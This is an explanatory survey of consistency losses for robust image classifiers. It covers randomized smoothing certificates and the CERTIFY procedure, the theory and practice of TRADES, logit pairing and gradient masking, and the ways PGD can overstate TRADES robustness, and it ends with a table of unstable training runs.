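# Consistency losses for adversarial and certified robustness: TRADES, stability training and KL terms between clean and noisy predictions

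## Adversarial perturbations, randomized smoothing and what a certificate promises

A classifier is robust when small changes to its input do not change its answer. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way usually lack this property. An attacker can take a photograph that the network labels correctly, alter it too slightly for a person to notice, and get a wrong label. One remedy is to add a consistency loss to the training objective, which penalises the network when its prediction on an image differs from its prediction on an altered copy. Because the loss compares two of the network's own predictions, it needs no label. Three well-known versions differ mainly in the copies they use. TRADES uses the worst copy an attack can find, stability training uses a copy with random noise added, and noise-consistency training uses several noisy copies and compares the prediction on each with their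 average.

Whether such a term helps depends on which of two quite different measures of robustness one uses. One of them, randomized smoothing, gives a proof for each image, and most of the evidence on the two noise-based losses is reported in terms of these certificates.

### Classifiers, perturbations and divergences

The network F takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the colour values of an image, and returns a vector F(x) of class probabilities that add up to one. Its vote f(x) is the most probable class. If F(x) gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the vote is "cat".

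*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of x but that the classifier assigns to a different class. Most papers measure this distance by the L2 or L∞ norm of the change δ = x′ − x. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ, so it limits the total change, which the attacker may spread across many entries or concentrate in one. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, so it limits the change to each colour value but sets no separate limit on the total. Under either norm, the inputs within ε of x form a ball around x.

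L∞ and L2 budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image, which is a small photograph, has 3,072 numbers. Changing every one of them by 8/255, a common L∞ budget, produces an L2 length of about 1.74. For larger images, an L2 length of 1.0 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8/255 each.

An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method, which Anderson and colleagues describe as an early attack, computes how the training loss changes with each input number and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves the result back into the ball whenever it falls outside. Neither method is guaranteed to find an adversarial example, even if one exists.

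The losses themselves rest on three quantities from information theory, all with natural logarithms below.

- Cross-entropy, for an input with true class y, is −log F_y(x), where F_y is the probability that F gives to y.
- Entropy is H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(p||q) = Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c). It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise.

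Suppose the clean photograph of the cat yields p = (0.9, 0.1) and a noisy copy yields q = (0.5, 0.5). The cross-entropy with the true label is 0.105 on the clean image and 0.693 on the copy, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693. KL(p||q) is 0.368 and KL(q||p) is 0.511, so a loss that uses KL has to specify the order of the arguments. If the clean prediction p replaces the label, the cross-entropy of q against it is −Σ p_c log q_c = H(p) + KL(p||q), here 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368. Minimising this cross-entropy therefore penalises disagreement between the two predictions as well as uncertainty in the clean one, whereas minimising KL penalises only the disagreement.

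### Robustness under attack and robustness with a proof

One way to measure robustness is to attack every test image and count how many keep the right label, which gives the empirical robust accuracy. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust and Accurate* that this is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the one used failed. Many defences that looked strong against the attacks of their day failed against stronger ones within a year or two.

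For each input, a certified defence either proves that no perturbation inside the ball changes the answer or makes no claim. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, report that a significant gap between the two remains for smoothed classifiers. They trace part of it to conservative statistical estimates and to properties of the network that the standard proof does not use.

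Some certification methods are deterministic. They either track the whole ball through the network layer by layer or bound how fast the output can change. They need no sampling when the model is in use, but they work poorly on large networks. Randomized smoothing requires sampling but treats the network as a black box, which is why it was the first approach to produce certificates on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes.

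### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The idea is to stop asking the network about x itself and to ask about many noisy versions of x. The base classifier f votes on x + ε, where ε is now random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that wins the most votes:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

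Earlier work, including a certificate by Li and colleagues, had already shown that g must be stable to some degree. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact amount. Let p_A be the probability that f votes for the top class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with L2 length below

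R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because 90% of standard normal draws fall below 1.28. All classes other than the top one share the probability 1 − p_A, which means p_B can be at most that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives the simpler and never larger radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

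Both formulas follow from a limit on how fast a class's vote share can change around x. When x moves by δ, Φ⁻¹ of that share changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ, however jagged the base classifier is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of robust network design, calls the transformed share 1/σ-Lipschitz, with a constant that depends on the noise level and not on the network. The top class is safe as long as its share exceeds one half, which means Φ⁻¹ of the share is positive. This value starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so it cannot reach zero before ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The first formula comes from the worst case, where the top class's value falls by ‖δ‖/σ and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The two values meet when 2‖δ‖/σ equals the difference between their starting points.

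Cohen and colleagues instead derive the radius from the worst case. Among all base classifiers with a given p_A, the one that loses votes fastest as x moves is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. The radius is therefore tight, meaning that p_A and p_B alone are not enough to prove a larger one. A particular network may still be far more stable than its certificate suggests. For example, the paper constructs a one-dimensional classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius around one point.

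With σ = 0.5 the simple form gives these values:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

Raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about half a unit of radius, so a large certified radius requires the classifier to predict the same class for nearly all noisy copies of the input. Consistency losses are connected to certificates only because a training method that makes noisy predictions agree on the right class raises p_A.

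The runner-up's probability matters most when votes scatter over many classes. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the first formula gives a certified radius of about 0.18, while the simple one gives none because Φ⁻¹(0.45) is negative. Delattre and colleagues stress this advantage for large σ, which spreads the votes out. However, the first formula requires bounding several probabilities at once and dividing the permitted error among them, which loosens each bound. Cohen and colleagues chose the simple form because they had observed that the votes missing from the top class tend to go to a single runner-up, in which case the two formulas give similar radii.

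The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. In n dimensions, a Gaussian draw has a typical length of σ√n. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, but the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The radius formula gives the same distance, 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.23, because the certificate is exact for a linear classifier. For several real networks, Ford and colleagues also compared the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find with the noise level at which each network errs 1% of the time. Most test points lay close to the linear prediction. This suggests that errors under random noise and errors under attack are largely the same, which gives some reason to hope that training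 against one will help with the other.

### How CERTIFY turns votes into a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY. Most later papers on smoothing use the same settings.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run them through the base classifier and take the most frequent vote as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
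3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 99.9%, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for proportions. The permitted error rate is α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh draws so that the choice of class doesn't bias the estimate upward. If the first step picks the wrong class, its count in the second will normally be low, and the procedure abstains. Sampling reduces the radius only slightly when p_A is away from the extremes. For example, if the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies "cat", the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p_A were known to be 0.99.

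The lower confidence bound on p_A greatly reduces the certified radius when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 copies agree, the true p_A might be 1, which would give an infinite radius, but a slightly lower value could have produced the same count. The bound has to allow for every p_A that would yield a unanimous vote with a probability of at least 0.001. The smallest of these solves p^100,000 = 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. No input can therefore receive a radius above roughly 3.8σ, however good the network is. More sampling barely helps, since a million draws would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. Certifying a larger radius requires a larger σ, and therefore a network that classifies reliably under more noise.

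The sampling is also slow. On a single graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that a tight bound still typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per input. They replace most of those passes by approximating the distribution of the noisy outputs with a formula and sampling from the approximation, which they report reduces computation per input nearly tenfold. The confidence bound then applies to draws from the approximation, so the certificate depends on the argument that the approximation holds.

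CERTIFY guarantees only that g's prediction will not change within the certified radius. That prediction may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover the base classifier on its own, so a user who certifies g and then deploys a single pass through F has no guarantee. The radius is measured in the L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, a certified L2 radius of 1.0 covers an L∞ attack only up to about 4.6/255 per colour value, well short of the usual 8/255.

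A certificate can also be false, with a probability of at most 0.1% per input. Over a test set of 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues computed a corrected lower bound for a whole ImageNet test sample and found that it differed negligibly from the uncorrected figure.

Running g in practice also requires sampling, and PREDICT, the routine that needs less computation, abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 draws on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change g's answer but may be able to make the vote close enough to force an abstention. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, regard the gap between what users understand by "guaranteed" robustness and what certificates provide as a security risk. That seems a fair criticism of how the guarantee is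 presented, given its many conditions, but the theorem is still valid.

### Why the base classifier has to learn from noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is not much use for one trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, so practically no noisy sample lands near the original. Cohen and colleagues observe that clean and noisy images occupy almost entirely separate regions of the input space. Training only on clean images does not optimize a network's predictions in the noisy region. Its predictions therefore vary across noisy samples, p_A falls towards or below one half, and the procedure abstains or returns a tiny radius. Lin and colleagues find that certified accuracy drops sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when networks are trained without noise.

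The standard fix is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise to every training image, keeps its label, and minimises ordinary cross-entropy. With m noisy copies per image, the objective is the average of −log F_y(x + δ_i) over the copies and the training set, where each δ_i is drawn from N(0, σ²I). Papers on smoothing compare every consistency loss against this baseline.

The choice of cross-entropy has a loose justification. Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of the probability that a noisy copy is classified correctly. Each classification is either right or wrong and gives no gradient, so Cohen and colleagues replace it with F_y, the predicted probability of the true class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log F_y over the noise is at least as large as −log of the average F_y, so minimising the first lowers an upper bound on the second. If two noisy copies give the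 true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first quantity is 0.399 and the second is 0.357. The two are equal only when the copies give the true class the same probability. Cross-entropy on noisy copies therefore already puts some mild pressure on predictions to be consistent, even without a separate consistency term.

The training noise should match the noise used for smoothing. When Cohen and colleagues held the smoothing noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise, certified accuracy fell whether the training noise was larger or smaller, and it fell more when the training noise was too small. Ford and colleagues compared Gaussian augmentation, using noise of varying strength, with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. Both methods increased the distance to the nearest error and the noise level that the networks tolerated, but Gaussian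 augmentation improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training did more to increase the distance under attack. TRADES, which trains against an attack, probably differs in a similar way from the two losses that train on noise.

Gaussian augmentation trains the classifier only to label each noisy copy correctly and does not directly optimize the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better training scheme existed. Stability training and noise-consistency training are two attempts at one.

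### Certified accuracy, average radius and two kinds of clean accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. An abstention counts as a failure. Cohen and colleagues obtained these figures on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and Gaussian augmentation alone (each column after the first is a radius):

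| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, which limits the radius to about 0.46 at σ = 0.12 and about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. As the noise grows, accuracy at radius zero falls from 83% to 47%, while the last column rises from 0% to 14%. Because σ sets this trade-off between accuracy and robustness before any consistency loss is added, comparing two losses at different σ is close to meaningless. The trade-off also depends on image size. Larger images stay recognisable under heavier noise, so σ and the radius can grow with resolution.

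The average certified radius (ACR) condenses a row of such a table into one number. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrongly classified inputs counted as zero. Suppose three of four images are classified correctly, with radii 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the fourth is classified wrongly, with a radius of 0.9. The ACR is (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and certified accuracy is 75% at radius zero and 50% at radius 0.5. *MACER* (2020), a paper on training for a larger radius, notes that the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy plotted against radius. ACR became the usual metric for new training methods, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) object in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that it rewards progress on easy inputs far more than on hard ones.

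Clean accuracy has two meanings here. For TRADES and other methods that researchers test by attack, it is the accuracy of the network on clean images, with one pass per image and no added noise. For certified results, it is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier on unperturbed test images, which is the certified accuracy at radius zero. These images are not attacked, but the smoothed classifier still decides by a vote over the network's predictions on heavily noised copies of them. The 66% at σ = 0.50 in the table is the accuracy of a smoothed classifier, so it is not directly comparable to the clean accuracy of a TRADES network.

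Horváth and colleagues report that a standard EfficientNet-B7 without smoothing reached 83.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while a smoothed ResNet-50 with a consistency term reached 57.2% at σ = 0.5. Part of that gap is due to the architecture, since EfficientNet-B7 is the stronger network. They list two figures for the smoothed model, 57.2% natural accuracy and 55.4% certified accuracy at radius zero. These presumably differ because certification abstains on some close votes that a plain prediction gets right. Differences of one or two points in clean accuracy between papers may be due only to which of these two measures each paper reports.

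## How TRADES penalises disagreement with the worst perturbation

TRADES is the only one of the three consistency losses that takes its altered copy from an attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES, short for "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization", in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Their entry won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. Fooling it took perturbations that were on average 11.41% larger than those that fooled the runner-up.

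The TRADES loss adds two terms: cross-entropy on the clean image, and a penalty, weighted by β, on the difference between the model's predictions for the clean image and for the most disruptive perturbed copy that a short attack can find. A theorem about two-class problems motivates the penalty, but the loss used in practice departs from that theorem in several places.

### Natural error and boundary error

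In the binary case, the classes are labelled y = −1 and y = +1, and the network returns a single score s(x) whose sign is the predicted class. The natural error R_nat is the probability that the sign is wrong on a clean input. The robust error R_rob is the probability that the ball of radius ε around a clean input contains a point x′ where the sign is wrong.

An input can add to the robust error in two ways. Either the classifier already gets x wrong, or it gets x right but its decision boundary, where the score is zero, passes within ε of x. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of the latter the boundary error, R_bdy. No input falls into both groups, so

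R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

The boundary error is therefore clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A classifier with 85% clean and 57% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 28%.

A toy example shows that the two errors can conflict. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], with stripes of width ε alternating between the negative and the positive class. The Bayes classifier, which always gives the most probable class, makes no natural errors here. But every point lies within ε of the next stripe, so an attacker can always push the input across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary to cross, but it is wrong on half of the inputs.

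| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The example works because robust error keeps the label of the original x even when x′ lies in a stripe of the other class, so the Bayes classifier is marked wrong at points where its answer is correct. This can only happen when the classes are closer together than the perturbation budget, and researchers disagree about whether real images force a similar choice between accuracy and robustness.

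### The upper bound and the sense in which it is tight

Neither error gives a gradient to train with, so training usually uses a surrogate loss φ(α), where α = s(x)y. This function is smooth, or at least sloping, and is large when the score has the wrong sign. Examples are the hinge loss max(1 − α, 0) and the exponential loss exp(−α).

Zhang and colleagues require the surrogate loss to be classification-calibrated. This means that at any point where the positive class has probability η ≠ 1/2, forcing the score to have the wrong sign must strictly raise the lowest achievable expected surrogate loss. Otherwise a classifier could minimise the surrogate and still predict the less probable class.

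A function ψ, which depends on the surrogate loss, measures this penalty for a wrong sign. Its inverse converts excess surrogate loss into an upper bound on excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so a surrogate loss 0.02 above its minimum guarantees a natural error at most 0.02 above the best possible. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so the same excess guarantees only a natural error within about 0.2 of the best possible.

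Write R*_nat for the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach, R_φ for the expected surrogate loss and R*_φ for its minimum. Theorem 3.1 then states that, for any λ > 0,

R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + E[max φ(s(x)s(x′)/λ)],

where the maximum runs over all x′ in the ball around x. The first term on the right covers the natural error and follows from earlier work on calibrated losses. The second covers the boundary error, and its proof takes three steps.

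1. The boundary error counts inputs that are classified correctly and lie within ε of the boundary. Counting all inputs within ε of the boundary, right or wrong, can only give a larger number.
2. An input lies that close to the boundary when some x′ in the ball has a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product s(x)s(x′) negative. Dividing by λ does not change the sign.
3. The surrogates in question are at least 1 wherever their argument is zero or negative, so φ(s(x)s(x′)/λ) is at least as large as the count.

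The first step removes the label y and leaves a comparison between two outputs of the same network. A problem stated in terms of labels therefore leads to a consistency loss. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the second term can then also use unlabelled images.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the bound is tight in the worst case. For any gap θ between 0 and 1, there are a data distribution, a score function and a λ for which the robust error exceeds R*_nat by exactly θ and the two sides of the bound are nearly equal. So no smaller bound of this form holds for all distributions and classifiers. The bound may still be loose for a given network. The proof uses a distribution on two points and a score that is negative everywhere, so the classifier has no decision boundary, and then shrinks λ until the second term vanishes. This proof shows that the conversion by ψ⁻¹ cannot be improved, but it reveals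 little about how well the second term estimates a nonzero boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound numerically by training a small network to separate the handwritten digits 1 and 3. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the right-hand side was roughly twice the left.

### From the theorem to the loss that people train with

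With more than two classes, the network F returns a vector of probabilities and the product of two scores no longer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues replace both surrogates with cross-entropy, once between the clean prediction and the label and once between the clean prediction and the prediction on x′. In the form that most later papers use, the TRADES loss is

−log F_y(x) + β · max KL(F(x)||F(x′)), with the maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

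The TRADES paper writes 1/λ in place of β and cross-entropy in place of KL. A footnote in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) notes that the released TRADES code searches for x′ by maximising KL. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, both write the whole objective with KL.

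The choice between cross-entropy and KL makes no difference to the search for the worst perturbation. Cross-entropy exceeds KL only by the entropy of the clean prediction, which stays fixed while x′ moves, so both have the same gradient and the same worst point. The weight update differs because training can change the clean prediction, and therefore its entropy. For the cat photograph, whose clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1), the entropy term adds 1.95 to the penalty at β = 6. The footnote's paper drops this term from its analysis as redundant, since the first term of the loss already pushes the network towards confident answers.

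The substitution also removes part of the theoretical backing. With two classes, the cross-entropy between two predictions that favour different classes is never below log 2 = 0.693, so, suitably scaled, it remains an upper bound on the number of changed class predictions. KL has no such lower bound. If the clean prediction is (0.51, 0.49) and the perturbed one is (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class has changed, but KL is only 0.0008. The KL version of TRADES measures how far the probabilities move, so a network could in principle have a tiny penalty and a large boundary error if its predictions were close to one half. The cross-entropy on the clean images counteracts this by pushing the predictions away from one half.

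The training loss also departs from the theorem in two smaller ways. Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to compensate. They also move λ from inside the surrogate loss to outside it. The bound holds for any positive λ inside the surrogate, but a small weight outside it can push the penalty below the quantity it was meant to bound.

*THAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training at ImageNet scale, objects that the tightness result holds only for two classes. It also argues that with a thousand classes, the KL term is mostly a sum over classes of near-zero probability, which are irrelevant to the predicted label. KL(F(x)||F(x′)) weights each class's contribution by its clean probability, so a single improbable class matters little, and this second objection depends on there being very many such classes. That is plausible for ImageNet but much less so for CIFAR-10,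 which has ten classes.

### Searching for the worst copy

Computing the exact maximum over the ball is infeasible for a deep network, so TRADES approximates it with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), training repeats these steps for each batch of 128 images.

1. Make a copy x′ of each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
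2. Compute the gradient of KL(F(x)||F(x′)) with respect to x′ and move every colour value by 0.007 in the direction of its sign.
3. Move any value that has left the ball back to its edge.
4. Do the second and third steps ten times in all.
5. Compute the full loss with the resulting x′ and update the weights, letting the gradient flow through both F(x) and F(x′).

The search starts with a little noise because the gradient of KL(F(x)||F(x′)) is zero at x′ = x, where KL has its minimum value of zero. The sign of the gradient is also zero there, so without noise x′ would never move. A displacement of 0.001 is enough, although the budget is 0.031. Close to x, the gradient is small because KL grows with the square of the displacement, but the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the first step already has full length. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, implements the same search with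 the same 0.001 start. This noise is unrelated to Gaussian augmentation, which uses a σ hundreds of times larger and trains on the noisy image itself.

Ten gradient steps for each weight update make training slow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, although others have since found ways to reuse the gradients.

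### How it differs from adversarial training on the label

Standard adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues established in 2018, also searches for a worst x′ in the ball, but it uses the label to define "worst", as the x′ that maximises −log F_y(x′). It minimises this maximum and has no separate term for the clean image. The search can start at x because the gradient of this loss is generally not zero there. When the network misclassifies an image, standard adversarial training pushes the perturbed prediction towards the true class. The second TRADES term only pushes the perturbed prediction to match the clean one, whether or not the clean one is right, while the first term corrects the clean prediction.

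Having separate terms gives the user a weight to adjust and changes how training proceeds. Dong and colleagues showed this by training a wide residual network with each method on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. On true labels, both methods reach nearly 100% training accuracy on clean and attacked images. On random labels, standard adversarial training failed to converge under every setting they tried, while TRADES with β = 6 still fitted almost every training image and its attacked copy.

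Dong and colleagues attribute the fact that TRADES converges on random labels, while standard adversarial training does not, to the clean cross-entropy term in TRADES. Early in training, this term's gradient is much larger than that of the KL term, so the network memorises the clean images first and then makes the predictions around them agree. Clean accuracy rose during roughly the first 25 epochs while robust accuracy did not. In standard adversarial training, a slight change in the weights can abruptly change the worst x′, and therefore the gradient. To test their explanation, Dong and colleagues added a clean cross-entropy term to standard adversarial training and gradually shifted the weight from it to the attacked images. The modified method also converged on random labels, which supports the explanation. TRADES and standard adversarial training perform similarly on true labels, so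 the experiment is better evidence of how TRADES learns than of how robust the trained network is.

### What a larger β buys

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The boundary error in the last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Boundary error |
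|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As β increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from about 91% to 96%, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task.

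With TRADES, a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy at β = 6, and 88.6% and 49.1% at β = 1. A comparable network trained with standard adversarial training reached 87.3% and 47.0%. TRADES was therefore slightly better on both measures at β = 1, while at β = 6 its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower and its robust accuracy 9.6 points higher. Stability training had 0.15% robust accuracy in the same comparison.

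All of these robust accuracies are results from 2019 against PGD, and they are upper estimates. How much they depend on the attack is clear from the β = 6 network, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues released it and invited others to attack it. Their code repository keeps the scores:

| Attack on the released CIFAR-10 network (β = 6) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (2019 setting) | 81.24% |
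| FGSM, a single step | 61.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD, the strongest listed | 52.92% |

AutoAttack is the usual standard today. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD, one looks for the nearest point of the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square, changes patches of the image by trial and error without using gradients. The released network's accuracy was 3.5 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD-20. Running ordinary PGD for fifty times as many steps had lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a longer run would not have exposed the shortfall. Still, most of the 2019 result held up, and the strongest attack on the list improved on AutoAttack by less than 0.2 points.

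### Where TRADES stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use TRADES as a baseline, mostly in its original form. *SORA* runs it with ten attack steps and β = 6, as the 2019 paper recommends for CIFAR-10. Better training recipes have raised its scores. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) quotes 84.33% clean accuracy and 55.19% under AutoAttack for a TRADES-trained WideResNet-28-10, which is smaller than the network Zhang and colleagues released. Its own method reaches 84.50% and 55.79% with the same architecture. The gain under AutoAttack is modest but larger than the standard deviation of the TRADES score, which was 0.23 points over three runs.

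Small networks do worse. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 keeps 46.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of several attacks, and adding a plug-in module called FTA2C raises that to 48.68%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% under AutoAttack for AWP, a 2020 method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Other work modifies the KL term, and *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* claims the best result at its time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

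Without extra tricks, TRADES should therefore reach between 47% and 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks, depending on the network and the recipe. Papers now often report improvements over it of one or two points, which is about the size of the error that a weak attack can introduce into the measured accuracy.

### The warning from logit pairing

Logit pairing, an earlier family of consistency losses, gave excellent results under PGD, but later evaluations largely overturned them. These losses act on logits, the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Kannan and colleagues proposed three versions in 2018. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, logit squeezing penalises large logits, and adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked copy.

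Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked such networks with larger steps, more steps and up to 10,000 random starting points per image. On MNIST, accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 70.6% under PGD with default settings to 5.0% under the strongest version, and accuracy with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. The two losses had made the loss surface around each image so bumpy that most gradient searches got stuck on a minor peak. Adversarial examples still existed, but the gradient no longer led to them, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

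Adversarial logit pairing, the method closest to TRADES, did better. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for adversarial training on half-clean, half-attacked batches. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a released network fell from 31.8% under default PGD to 3.6% under a stronger attack. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the method may add some robustness, but much less than its inventors claimed. They leave open whether that gain is real or another effect of the distorted loss surface.

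Zhang and colleagues stress two differences between TRADES and adversarial logit pairing. TRADES finds x′ by maximising the same disagreement that it then penalises, whereas adversarial logit pairing maximises the classification loss and penalises a different quantity. TRADES also compares predictions with a calibrated loss instead of the L2 distance between logits. Neither difference rules out gradient masking, because training can lower the TRADES penalty either by making the network's predictions agree throughout the ball or by making the disagreement hard to find in ten gradient steps.

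### When TRADES overstates robustness

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES training runs produce networks that are much less robust than PGD suggests. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and a batch size of 256, changing only the random seed between runs. One network had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another had 28.7% and 10.4%. This second network also had higher clean accuracy, 55.9% against 53.6%, so choosing between the two by either PGD or clean accuracy would have selected the one with about half the accuracy under AutoAttack.

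The telltale sign was that Square alone, which sees no gradients, reduced the faulty network to 12.2%, far below the roughly 19% that each of the other three attacks in AutoAttack left. An attacker who knows the gradients has strictly more information, and when the gradients do worse than trial and error they are misleading. Li and colleagues call a run unstable when PGD accuracy exceeds accuracy under Square by at least eight points. Out of ten runs per setting on CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1, these were unstable:

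| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

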